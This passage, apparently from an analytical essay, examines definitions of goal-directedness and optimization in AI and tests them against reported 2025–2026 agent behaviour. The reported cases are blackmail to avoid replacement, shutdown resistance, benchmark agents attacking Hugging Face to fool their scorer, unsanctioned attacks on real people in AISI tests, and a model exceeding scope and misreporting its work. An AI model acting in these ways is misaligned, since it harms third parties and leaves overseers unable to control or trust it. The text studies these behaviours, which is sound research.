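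The critic considers two ways MIRI could repair the argument. First, the AI might have to build its stadiums while under attack, for example from hackers or an army. This is a reasonable worry if governments use AI to compete for dominance, but an AI that defends itself against hackers needn't defend itself against its lawful owners. Second, if an AI is clever enough and pursues some goals, training might also give it the other characteristics of goal-pursuing agents in general. The critic thinks MIRI may have something like this in mind but should have stated it as a premise, and doubts that it is true.

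The critic illustrates this doubt with two ways developers could get AI to build stadiums. They could combine an AI project manager, legal team and construction team, all proven on many smaller projects, or they could train one AI in a detailed simulation of a city. The behaviour needed to build stadiums would then come from the smaller projects or the simulation, so explaining it would not require a general tendency towards agency.

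The critic also describes coding systems that seemed intent on writing programs that pass their tests, and sometimes cheated to do so. If passing tests had been their overriding goal, they could have persuaded users to ease the specifications or drop the tests. The critic had used them a lot and had never seen them do that. This was one person's experience with the systems of 2025, but it illustrates how narrow a behavioural goal can be. An agent may persistently overcome one class of obstacle without ever treating the user as an obstacle.

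### Replies to the critic

One reply to *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* was that people already know how to build stadiums, so they can divide the work into parts and check each one, but nobody knows in advance what the parts of a task like eliminating all diseases are. The AI would have to create further AI systems as it went along, and people wouldn't understand the resulting collection. Training also selects from all the systems that look good in training, many of which could behave differently afterwards. MIRI's critic answered that eliminating disease is a bigger job of the same kind. It takes exceptionally good science, negotiation and office politics, but it still doesn't require getting rid of threatening agents.

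Another commenter thought the stadium was too small a goal. They argued that an AI that wanted to run a stadium forever and maximise its income would have reason to take over the global economy and make stadium tickets the standard currency. The critic replied that this replaces a task with a goal. The original assumption was only that the AI successfully builds stadiums, which leaves open what it wants, if anything. Such an AI might want to build as many as possible, or it might want to do what the city council asks.

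The same commenter offered a mathematical reply. Suppose that 99 per cent of goal-directed systems are dangerous and that 90 per cent of stadium builders are harmless. If there are 1,000 goal-directed systems, only 10 of them are harmless. If stadium builders are all goal-directed and nine in ten of them are harmless, there can be at most 11 of them. In general, with *A*<sup>c</sup> meaning that a system is harmless,

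*P*(*X* | *Y*) ≤ *P*(*A*<sup>c</sup> | *Y*) / *P*(*A*<sup>c</sup> | *X*).

Diagnostic dilution can therefore seriously mislead us only if systems that do long tasks are a very small fraction of goal-directed systems. The commenter found this implausible because systems that do long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed systems.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't make the argument work. When MIRI and others say that most goal-directed systems would be dangerous, they mean most *possible* systems, and as the critic pointed out, the systems people build to do useful work are bound to be a tiny part of those. Long tasks can be the standard example and still be a small part of the category. To use the inequality against the critic, we would need a probability distribution over goal-directed systems in which useful ones are common and nearly all systems are dangerous. Defending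 that distribution would already involve showing that most useful systems are dangerous.

Some readers objected to the children example for a related reason. It works only if all 32-bit integers are equally likely, and one reader pointed out that the integers in real programs are mostly small. This point makes the criticism stronger, because we know roughly how large the integers in real programs are, but there is no agreed way to estimate how common different goals are among possible AI systems.

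Another reader suggested that competition could supply the missing premise, because versions of a system that can't defend themselves against some source of failure would lose out to versions that can. This is a better reply because it concerns the systems people build. It still needs a reason why the people choosing between versions would count their own ability to stop the system as a source of failure. They might if rivals could use the same off switch, or if stopping an AI for checks took too much time.

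The critic has shown that a conclusion about goal-directed systems in general doesn't automatically apply to systems that do long tasks. But it would also be a mistake to infer that those systems are safe. A stadium builder doesn't have to eliminate anyone, but how likely it is to try remains an open question. Training could produce a builder that cares more about stadiums than about its instructions.

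### What success at longer tasks settles

AI systems complete much longer tasks in 2026 than they did in 2023, so Soares's explanation for why they seemed to want so little no longer applies. If he was right, they should by now show more wanting in the behaviourist sense. They very likely do, since an agent that completes a long task has nearly always had to get past something that went wrong. MIRI already saw a trend in OpenAI's o1, which reasons for longer before it answers and which MIRI described as pursuing tasks more tenaciously than earlier models. This is good evidence that real systems fit the undemanding behavioural definitions, at least if we count the model and its surrounding program as one system. It also refutes the claim that a system built around a language model could never keep to a target through a long piece of work.

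Christiano and Soares both expected AI to get better at long tasks, so the improvement doesn't show whose view is right. Researchers could learn more by interrupting an agent halfway through a task and giving it a different one. If the agent takes up the new task with the same ingenuity, its target came from the user. If it quietly carries on with the old task, or puts less effort into the new one, something in the system has a target that the new instruction didn't change. Researchers could also give a model many unrelated tasks and check whether it works towards the same thing in all of them, such as a good score. Results from either experiment are weaker evidence if the agent can tell a test from real work.

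How developers made longer tasks possible also matters. If they did it mainly by writing better programs around the model, the long-term goal is in a part people can read and edit, as Greenblatt described. But he conceded that this advantage would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. A commenter on *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* thought that models such as o1 had already moved in that direction. Their developers had rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers, and the commenter had the impression that they now treat any request as such a problem, guess what would count as solving it, and pursue that even when nobody is checking.

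## Optimization as search inside the system

Watching an AI deal with late deliveries doesn't reveal whether it would also resist a cancelled contract, but looking inside it might. The best-known definition based on a system's internals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper counts a system as an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

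This definition excludes several cases that are problems for behavioural definitions. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search through options. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. A thermostat reliably warms the house, but it doesn't compare options either.

### Mesa-optimizers

Training a neural network is a search in which a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score on some measure. The resulting network may only apply rules that scored well, or it may run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that searches a *mesa-optimizer* and the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*. Programmers choose the base optimizer's measure, but nobody chooses the mesa-optimizer's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

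The objective a system searches for can therefore differ from the one its developers rewarded, as in CoinRun, where the agent learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin. If developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze and every door in training is red, an agent that searches for routes to red things will score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

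Training doesn't always have a reason to produce a searcher. Noughts and crosses needs only a few simple rules. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when search would pay. Say that training can supply *P* bits of optimization in total, and the task comes in *N* varieties that each need a different policy. A network that can do *x* bits of searching by itself costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, and training spreads the remainder evenly over the varieties. Each variety then gets

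(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

If each bit of search takes 100 bits to build (an invented figure), adding one provides 1 more bit of optimization on each variety of task but takes away 100/*N* bits, where *N* is the number of varieties. Search is therefore worth building only if there are more than 100 varieties. A preference for compact networks also favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on running time favours habits instead, because following a habit is faster than searching.

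Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there was no general, precise definition of "optimizer", which made it hard to tell whether a given network was one. In a footnote, they also say they are assuming that search leads to coherent objectives, though it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

### The chess engine

A traditional chess engine clearly meets the definition. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and rates each of its moves by the lowest score the opponent can force. If move A can lead to a score of +3 or −1 and move B to +1 or +0.5, depending on the opponent's reply, the engine rates A at −1 and B at +0.5, and plays B.

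If someone takes the board away in the middle of a game, a chess engine does nothing about it, although its only objective is to win, because its search covers only positions and moves. For the same reason, chess programs don't try to close other programs to get more memory. A faster computer would only help the engine find better moves. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which is otherwise very pessimistic, makes the same point about the Go program AlphaGo, whose hypotheses cover only sequences of board positions.

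So the derivation claim is false for this definition as it stands. To work out what is missing, we can add one thing at a time to the engine and ask what its search could find when somebody tries to unplug it.

| What the engine has | What its search can find |
| --- | --- |
| Chess positions and moves | Nothing, because no position contains a plug |
| Also a model of the room, including the computer it runs on | That the game will end early |
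| Also plans that act on the room | Ways to keep the computer on until checkmate |
| Also an objective of winning as many games as possible, for ever | Ways to keep the computer on permanently and get more computers |

Large-scale planned power-seeking therefore requires a model of the wider world that includes the system itself, plans that act on that world, and an objective that extends beyond the task. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this view when they say they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. A system with all three features might still not seek power, because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits or because its objective penalizes doing so. Habits that happen to gather resources can also develop in a system without these features.

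Restricting a system's outputs doesn't guarantee that it won't plan to influence the world, because that depends on which effects its search considers. A chess engine may output only moves, but people see those moves on a screen. If its search took account of the effect on spectators, it might play an exciting line to keep someone from unplugging it. By contrast, an engine that controls a robot arm can move physical pieces even though its search covers only the chess game.

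Yudkowsky expects an AI that does useful work to have much of what the chess engine lacks. In a written discussion with Ngo in September 2021, he accepted that an AI that only proves theorems could plausibly become superhuman without being an agent. He thought science was different, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments in it. He compared hoping to get one ability without the other to trying to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Such a system is possible in principle, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably be able to drive blue cars too. Ngo replied that understanding how to affect the world comes in degrees, and an AI could have a little of it, depending on its training data.

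### Danger in the plan

Ngo also asked whether a planning system could be safe if it only wrote plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the work, not from whatever does it. He imagined a time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no beliefs or desires, but it may well output instructions for building nanomachines that kill its programmers if that would lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any of his answers to Ngo as his "main" argument.

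Ngo then proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but he argued that it would become the dangerous planner, without any internal change, if somebody described the actual world to it as a hypothetical. Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky granted the difference but said it amounts to one line of code.

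The underlying claim is that most plans that achieve something very hard in the real world gather resources and remove obstacles. Bensinger's example in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is a plan to emulate whole human brains on fast computers. Such a plan would usually require knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. It would also be more likely to work if it secured extra resources and eliminated threats, and people could be both resources and threats. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* adds that the same problem arises for an AI with an inner optimizer and for an "oracle" that only outputs plans, because the problem comes from the difficulty of the search.

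This argument does avoid one question about definitions, because we can ask whether a plan would cure ageing without deciding whether the planner wants to. Its coverage is also easier to defend, since people who ask an AI for a cure will want a plan that works. When Shah sent Yudkowsky a summary in which misaligned planning was dangerous even without an "agent" that wanted the result, Yudkowsky replied that he would rather stop using the word "agent" altogether.

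But this replaces "goal" with another vague word, "consequentialism", which is Yudkowsky's name for reasoning of this kind. In an exchange that appears alongside his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo should be asking how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction. This is the coverage claim with "consequentialist" in place of "goal". Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense, and that he wanted evidence that it was crisp enough to support robust predictions.

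### Which plans a system proposes

Even if most successful plans are dangerous, a system proposes only some of them. Write *q*(*π*) for the probability that it proposes plan *π*. The probability that a successful plan is dangerous is then

Σ *q*(*π*) over plans that are successful and dangerous ÷ Σ *q*(*π*) over all successful plans.

Counting plans gives the right answer only if *q* is roughly equal for all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 plans would succeed and 990 of them are dangerous:

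| How the system arrives at a plan | Chance that the plan is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| It picks a successful plan at random | 99% |
| It picks at random, but a check rejects 99 in 100 dangerous plans | about 50% |
| It is 1,000 times as likely to propose any given safe plan as any given dangerous one | about 9% |
| Both of the last two | about 0.1% |

Turner makes this objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. By "psychology" he means only the processes by which an AI decides what to do next. He points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while this argument is about most successful plans, and that both need an assumption about how the system selects plans. An AI that is averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people. Considering only safe plans may make an AI less successful, and the world determines by how much.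 If no safe plan would work, the danger comes from the task itself. Otherwise, it also depends on whether the AI accepts being less successful.

Bensinger weights his random draw by length. If shorter plans are more likely, many of the most likely ones may just consist of running a short program, which may itself be an AI that works out the rest. Whether such a plan is dangerous depends on how that AI chooses what to do, which is the question the random draw was supposed to avoid.

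He also gives a reason to expect something like a random draw. Human plans resemble one another because humans share values and ways of thinking, and he argues that current methods are on track to produce AI whose plans lack this resemblance. Training on human text doesn't reassure him, since a system can imitate people well without working as people do. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that training favours *simple* networks among those that do well, so it isn't a random draw from all successful networks. Simple networks needn't be safe, but the objection means we can learn little from the share of dangerous plans among all successful plans alone. Bensinger's point about imitation also concerns how the system works inside, while *q* depends on what it proposes. A system trained on human text starts out proposing mostly the kinds of plans people write. We don't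 know how much of that tendency survives when developers train it hard on tasks no person has completed.

The checks in the table are also less reliable than they look. The second row assumes that reviewers find the dangerous plans they miss no more attractive than other plans. But a system that generates many plans and keeps the one its reviewers like best will tend to pick one they have misjudged. Ngo suggested that training might produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that for a system designing nanomachines, 1 per cent spent on how to kill its operators would be lethal.

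Shah was more hopeful. He agreed that this kind of reasoning is a major worry and that people will build systems that do it, but he thought it frightening only when aimed at a bad goal. He also thought that an AI would need to be more intelligent to cause extinction if it only proposed plans and didn't execute them, because the plan would have to be complicated enough to fool the people following it. His first point makes the content of the goal matter again, so it also matters whether an AI contains anything we could call its goal.

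### Whether networks contain a goal

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that trained networks generally don't contain a separate goal. They reject the argument that training will probably produce *schemers*, AIs that behave well in order to gain power later, because a schemer could have almost any goal while a well-behaved AI needs a fairly specific one. Some versions of this argument picture an AI as a general engine for achieving goals, with a "goal slot" (Carlsmith's term) that could hold anything. A chess engine does work this way, so reversing the sign of its scores makes it play to lose with the same skill.

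Belrose and Pope defend *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI has learned many habits, triggered by different situations, which we summarise by talking about goals. They contrast this with *goal realism*, the view that goals explain the AI's behaviour. To predict what an AI will pursue, they would look at the behaviour in its training data.

Their case against counting starts with a parody of the argument. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible pairs. Networks trained this way learn to add, even though almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets most other sums wrong. If we went by counting, we would wrongly expect the network to fail on new sums. Researchers can deliberately build networks that fit their training data perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training doesn't produce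 them.

Goal realism would offer a reply to the parody. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested spreading probability evenly only over things that explain other things. If goals explain behaviour, we could count goals without counting behaviours, and the argument about schemers would survive even though the one about addition fails. Belrose later stressed that the attack on goal realism is only meant to block this reply, so anyone who already rejects counting arguments doesn't need it.

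The main argument against a goal slot is that it makes a system less efficient. A system that could pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present one, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one task. Engineers also usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separate parts. This argument is persuasive for a system that does one thing, but weaker for a general assistant, which may need to pursue a different goal for each user. One planning method that works for many goals could be more compact than a separate set of habits for each, just as a method for solving mazes can be more compact than a list of turns for each maze.

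Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can search for plans that meet an objective without pursuing that objective in any general way. For example, a hospital planner could generate *N* surgical plans with a language model, use a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice suit, and choose the plan with the lowest chance. This planner fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. But with a very large *N*, it would probably choose an absurd plan that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. It would not favor blackmail, since plans that mention blackmail don't look like past plans that avoided lawsuits.

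The example supports the doubt in Hubinger and colleagues' footnote about whether search is sufficient for a coherent objective. But this planner scores the wording of a plan and never predicts what would happen if the staff followed it, so, like the chess engine, it lacks a model of the wider world. If it used an accurate simulation of the hospital and the courts, a large enough search might well find that bribing a judge prevents lawsuits.

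Goal reductionists also deny that goals have precise contents. A frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, and Belrose and Pope think no further fact settles which it is really aiming at. On their view, training only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the AI is likely to meet. That may be enough when those situations are familiar, but an AI may one day have a real chance to prevent its own shutdown. Developers can't safely rehearse that situation, and two sets of habits that agree everywhere in training could differ there. Some arguments for scheming also don't depend on counting possible goals. For example, an AI might acquire a goal early in training, understand its situation later, and then behave well to protect the goal.

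### Evidence of learned search

Researchers can now look for search inside some networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning algorithm.

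Bush and colleagues first trained *probes*, simple programs that predict particular facts from a network's internal activity, including the direction in which the agent would later push a box from each square. The probes detected these plans before the agent acted on them. Since a probe might detect something the network never uses, the researchers then altered the internal plan directly, and the agent's behaviour changed with it. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time. The agent forms plans in a way that strongly resembles a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

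*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how a Sokoban network works. Certain channels in its memory store the path it will push a box along, and the network's connections extend that path square by square. If the path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it so that another path can replace it.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally surrounds it. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the network can use information about positions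 up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how it does so varies a great deal with the position. These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it could do so along a few promising lines without running a full tree search.

Language models plan too, at least over short stretches. Ngo remarked to Yudkowsky that someone who plans a poem only a few words ahead can still write a highly polished one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes before it starts a line. When they suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit" instead.

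These experiments found plans, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicit objective, which is harder to identify. A Sokoban network that extends paths from boxes and targets until they meet may work without scoring finished plans, so it is debatable whether it "represents" the aim of getting boxes onto targets or just has that aim built into how it extends paths. The Sokoban and chess networks also plan only over a board, like the chess engine. A language model contains information about computers, companies and AI systems, but choosing a rhyme in advance is very different from choosing words for their effect on any of these.

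A network could have goals in some other sense even if researchers found no search in it. In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat that misses a mouse. The failure changes small parts of the cat's brain, and next time it acts on the changed patterns without necessarily searching for anything at that moment. The patterns all help it catch the mouse because earlier failures shaped them that way. Someone who inspected the cat's neurons one by one might find no search, even though the cat is good at catching mice.

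## Which senses current AI agents satisfy, and what they do

Developers now run language models as agents that work for hours or days at a time, so people can check the coverage claim against real systems. Experiments and incident reports show how hard and how consistently an agent works towards a result, and what it does when the permitted methods fail. They provide much less evidence about whether it would pursue the same result later in a different task.

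### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Success rates alone don't separate these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore first measured how well a model did on each part of a task by itself, and then how much of that ability it used on the whole task. Their measure is

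(R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>),

where R is the model's average result, R<sub>0</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and R<sub>max</sub> is the result it would get by making full use of the abilities it showed on the parts. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to build towers of 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing its best.

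In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks of unknown height. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by up to a tenth. In some tasks the model had to build the tallest possible tower, and in others two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions.

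Most of them fell short of full effort even on these small tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model.

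Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop in effort. Competing goals might explain it. Developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that skips a measurement may be pursuing one of those goals too. The experiments place the models of early 2025 partway along the behavioural scale for goals that a user assigns. They tested only the goal in the prompt, so they don't show whether those models had any goals of their own.

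*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) later varied the agent's environment. The agent kept to its goal when the changes didn't make the task harder, and when it had to achieve something else first. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour. In Flint's terms, it was an optimizing system with respect to some disturbances but not others.

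### Consistent and inconsistent failure

An agent that works hard may still not work towards the same thing each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether to expect capable models to fail consistently, like a clock that always runs ten minutes fast, or inconsistently, like a clock that jumps about. Only consistent failure resembles the pursuit of a wrong goal.

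To measure the difference, they gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Incoherence here is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias² plus variance. This share can grow while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.06 to 0.01 and variance stays at 0.04, the total error halves from 0.10 to 0.05, but the incoherent share doubles from 40 to 80 per cent.

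Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the incoherent share of their errors. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and found that longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which one would not expect from a model with a settled preference for survival.

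They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is good evidence that the models of 2025 are not expected-utility maximizers over long tasks. It is weaker evidence that they don't want things in the behaviourist sense, because a system can stray a good deal from its target and still return to it.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the evidence. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe training had not meaningfully rewarded the models for anything else. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. They also found that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged. They doubt that agents can usually average attempts in the real world, because they can't take back their actions,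 but they expect other ways of correcting errors to help too.

### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

Two experiments from 2025 became the standard examples of AI systems protecting themselves. In one of them, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model handled email for an invented company and learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair. Some did this even when the replacement would have the same goal, so protecting the assigned goal can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail was the one conspicuous way to avoid replacement, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might have been continuing the story. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use.

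The other experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, tested whether models resist shutdown. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, a model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models did, and the researchers concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate.

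Researchers at Google DeepMind reran an early version of the test and attributed the resistance to an ambiguous prompt, which instructed the models both to finish the questions and to allow the shutdown without specifying which took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted after clearer instructions, so ambiguity doesn't explain every case.

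Even if we take the results at face value, they support a modest claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three:

- Some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some future leading systems will do so too.
- Without substantial intervention, some of them will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The tests directly address the first claim, but the argument for AI risk depends on something like the third. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that one could read most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance.

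A model that disables a shutdown script to answer more questions overcomes an attempt to stop it, so during that task it fits even a demanding behavioural definition of an optimizer. The experiment does not show that the model would resist being shut down after the last question.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

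According to an early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI said its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Three outside researchers, two from METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI and reached a stranger conclusion.

According to the reconstruction in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper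 with the scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The evidence for this motive comes largely from about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Such reasoning can be misleading, but these agents made no apparent effort to disguise it, even while trying to falsify the record of their actions. Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, and joined anyway. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

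The goal of passing their own tests doesn't explain everything the agents did, though. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Other agents recruited them, choosing those with little of their budget left and telling some that they had nothing to lose because they had already seen a flag, so the sacrifice was often small. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the investigators, reports that agents often helped their "peers" even when it did nothing for their own tasks. To predict this behavior, an observer would have to assume that the agents cared about the group's success as well as their own.

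One agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another, which had found the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to manipulate people. Neither behaved like a system that pursues a score by every available means.

It is hard to say how likely an agent was to join the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part, but this leaves out agents that hadn't already found the board, where cheating was the main topic. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 that took part were 3.5 per cent of the total, which includes agents that never had the choice to join.

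The benchmark may have encouraged this behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out that agents in the benchmark are told to hack and threatened with failure for using the wrong method, and that many of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. According to the commenter, the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible. Other commenters questioned the investigation's independence because OpenAI defined its scope and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they could not run the main model involved. They also relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

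Despite these limits, the incident is strong evidence that the agents were optimizers in the behaviourist sense. They pursued a target for days and overcame repeated obstacles. Much of this persistence came from the group, because when one agent crashed or ran out of budget, others would continue its project. Their work was therefore partly directed by the messages they left for each other.

The incident also looks like the consistent failure that Hägele and colleagues thought less likely, but it falls under their exception, because passing the test was not the same as doing what OpenAI wanted. The message board may also have reduced the scatter they measured, since one agent's mistake no longer had to make the whole effort fail.

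### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident in the same month. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations without permission, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions.

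| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. These figures are weak evidence of how often such things would happen elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent.

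According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led them to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task can't be the only cause. Nobody had specifically told them to avoid manipulating people, and AISI can't yet say when they understood that the people were real. They didn't try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which one might expect them to do if they wanted freedom or computing power in general.

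Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name fits a system that fulfills a request in a way the user would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

Clearer instructions don't reliably solve the problem. AISI (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations where no real people were at risk. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some runs, Astra continued after reading that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

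An agent that looks for such excuses seems to give the rule some weight, though too little. The agent may also have suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI accepts that this could have affected the results. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, across OpenAI's own alignment tests, Astra broke such rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be correct, because the tests differ and AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. If so, Astra behaves better on average but worse in one kind of situation, which is hard to describe with a single score for how well it follows instructions.

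### Persistence and scope

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and how it reported its work to users.

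Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to find the balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within the permitted scope.

This is close to the trait that Everitt and colleagues measured in 2025, when the usual problem was that models did too little. They had already pointed out that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Training that removes an agent's reluctance to take a tenth measurement may also remove its reluctance to use an unauthorised service. If so, developers' demand for useful agents moves those agents along the behavioural scale, as Soares predicted. This does not explain where the agents' targets come from.

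### Whether the definition still matters

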